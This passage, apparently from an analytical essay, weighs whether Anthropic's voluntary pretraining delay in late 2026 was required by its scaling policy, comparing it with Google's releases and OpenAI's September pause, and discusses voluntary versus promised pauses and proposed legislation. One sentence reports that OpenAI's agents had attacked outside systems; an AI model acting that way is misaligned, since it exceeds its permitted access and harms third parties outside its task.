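There is better evidence that Anthropic had planned the delay for some time. The newsletter notes that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Anthropic listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The newsletter argues that the November announcement repeated old news in a more flattering form. But it also concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the filing makes it more likely that the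 delay is real.

### What Google and OpenAI did meanwhile

Google released several models in the month Anthropic had originally planned to begin pretraining. It made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) also lists a smaller model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and reports Google's claim that Neon keeps the same level of protection against severe misuse as Carbon.

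Google kept up a fast pace of releases while Anthropic was holding back, and a company in Anthropic's position might be expected to look for an excuse to continue. These releases came before Amodei's essay, so they were not a response to it, and they do not show that Google was careless.

OpenAI had already paused on its own. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September the company halted training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security. OpenAI said the competitive disadvantage was real. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

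But Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* reports that OpenAI announced even more powerful models in the months after its pause. It also notes that OpenAI's statement of 30 November doesn't mention laws or government action, although Amodei had asked for legislation hours earlier.

OpenAI's pause counts against the critic's argument, because the company had its own competitor clause and still stopped while others continued. But it paused after its agents had attacked outside systems, which gave it a more immediate reason to stop than Anthropic had in November.

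### Whether Appendix A required Anthropic's delay

The delay was almost certainly voluntary. The commitments in Appendix A that can require a delay apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop. Anthropic did not announce that it had met the threshold until 10 November, at least two weeks after it told investors about the delay.

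Anthropic could still have expected its next model to qualify, but it would also have needed good evidence about its competitors. Google's releases make it harder to claim a clear lead. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, so Anthropic probably can't tell either.

OpenAI now plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That might help Anthropic judge whether it has a lead, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards are good.

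The conditions for ending the delay don't fit Appendix A either. Amodei said that Anthropic would look at its safety and security progress in January, which is a much looser test than Appendix A's requirement of a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic's main policy includes an unconditional plan to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, and to extend this protection to more uses once models can help experts develop new weapons. If a new model would have fallen short of that plan, holding it back from general release was partly a way of following the policy. But Amodei's explanation was more general, and Anthropic could have had misuse other than weapons in mind.

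### What a chosen pause shows about a promised one

The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic would have used every exception it could find. No rule made it wait, at least one competitor was moving quickly, and it had warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue. According to Amodei, as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), the company had also held Mythos back for four months earlier in the year.

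It is hard to say how much the latest delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but the price alone doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. According to techtrenches.dev, MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, so index funds had to buy the shares anyway.

A company that pauses by choice can end the pause when the disadvantages become too great. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to wait until it met the required security standard, and meeting the next standard might have taken years. Anthropic's willingness to wait for six weeks, or even four months, is weak evidence of whether it would wait for two years.

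A promise to pause can also influence other people before anyone has paused. If a competitor knows that Anthropic will stop at a certain threshold, it may be more willing to promise the same. A government can plan for the pause, and employees can object if it does not happen. A pause that the company chooses without having promised it offers none of these benefits in advance. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will encourage others to slow down, but they have to guess whether Anthropic will slow down again. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested the company would not stand alone and watch competitors pass it, so its choices may still depend on its rivals, much as they did under the old exception.

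In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants a law that would stop developers from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power for AI research, because it would give companies an incentive to build safer technology.

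That closely resembles the pause commitment in version 2, and Karnofsky's explanation of how it made Anthropic build better classifiers. The main difference is that the law would apply to everyone, so a company would have less reason to ask for a competitor clause. Anthropic's Board could restore a similar rule to the RSP by the procedure it used to remove the old one. But until Congress passed the law, the rule would bind only Anthropic, and the company rewrote its policy to avoid that.
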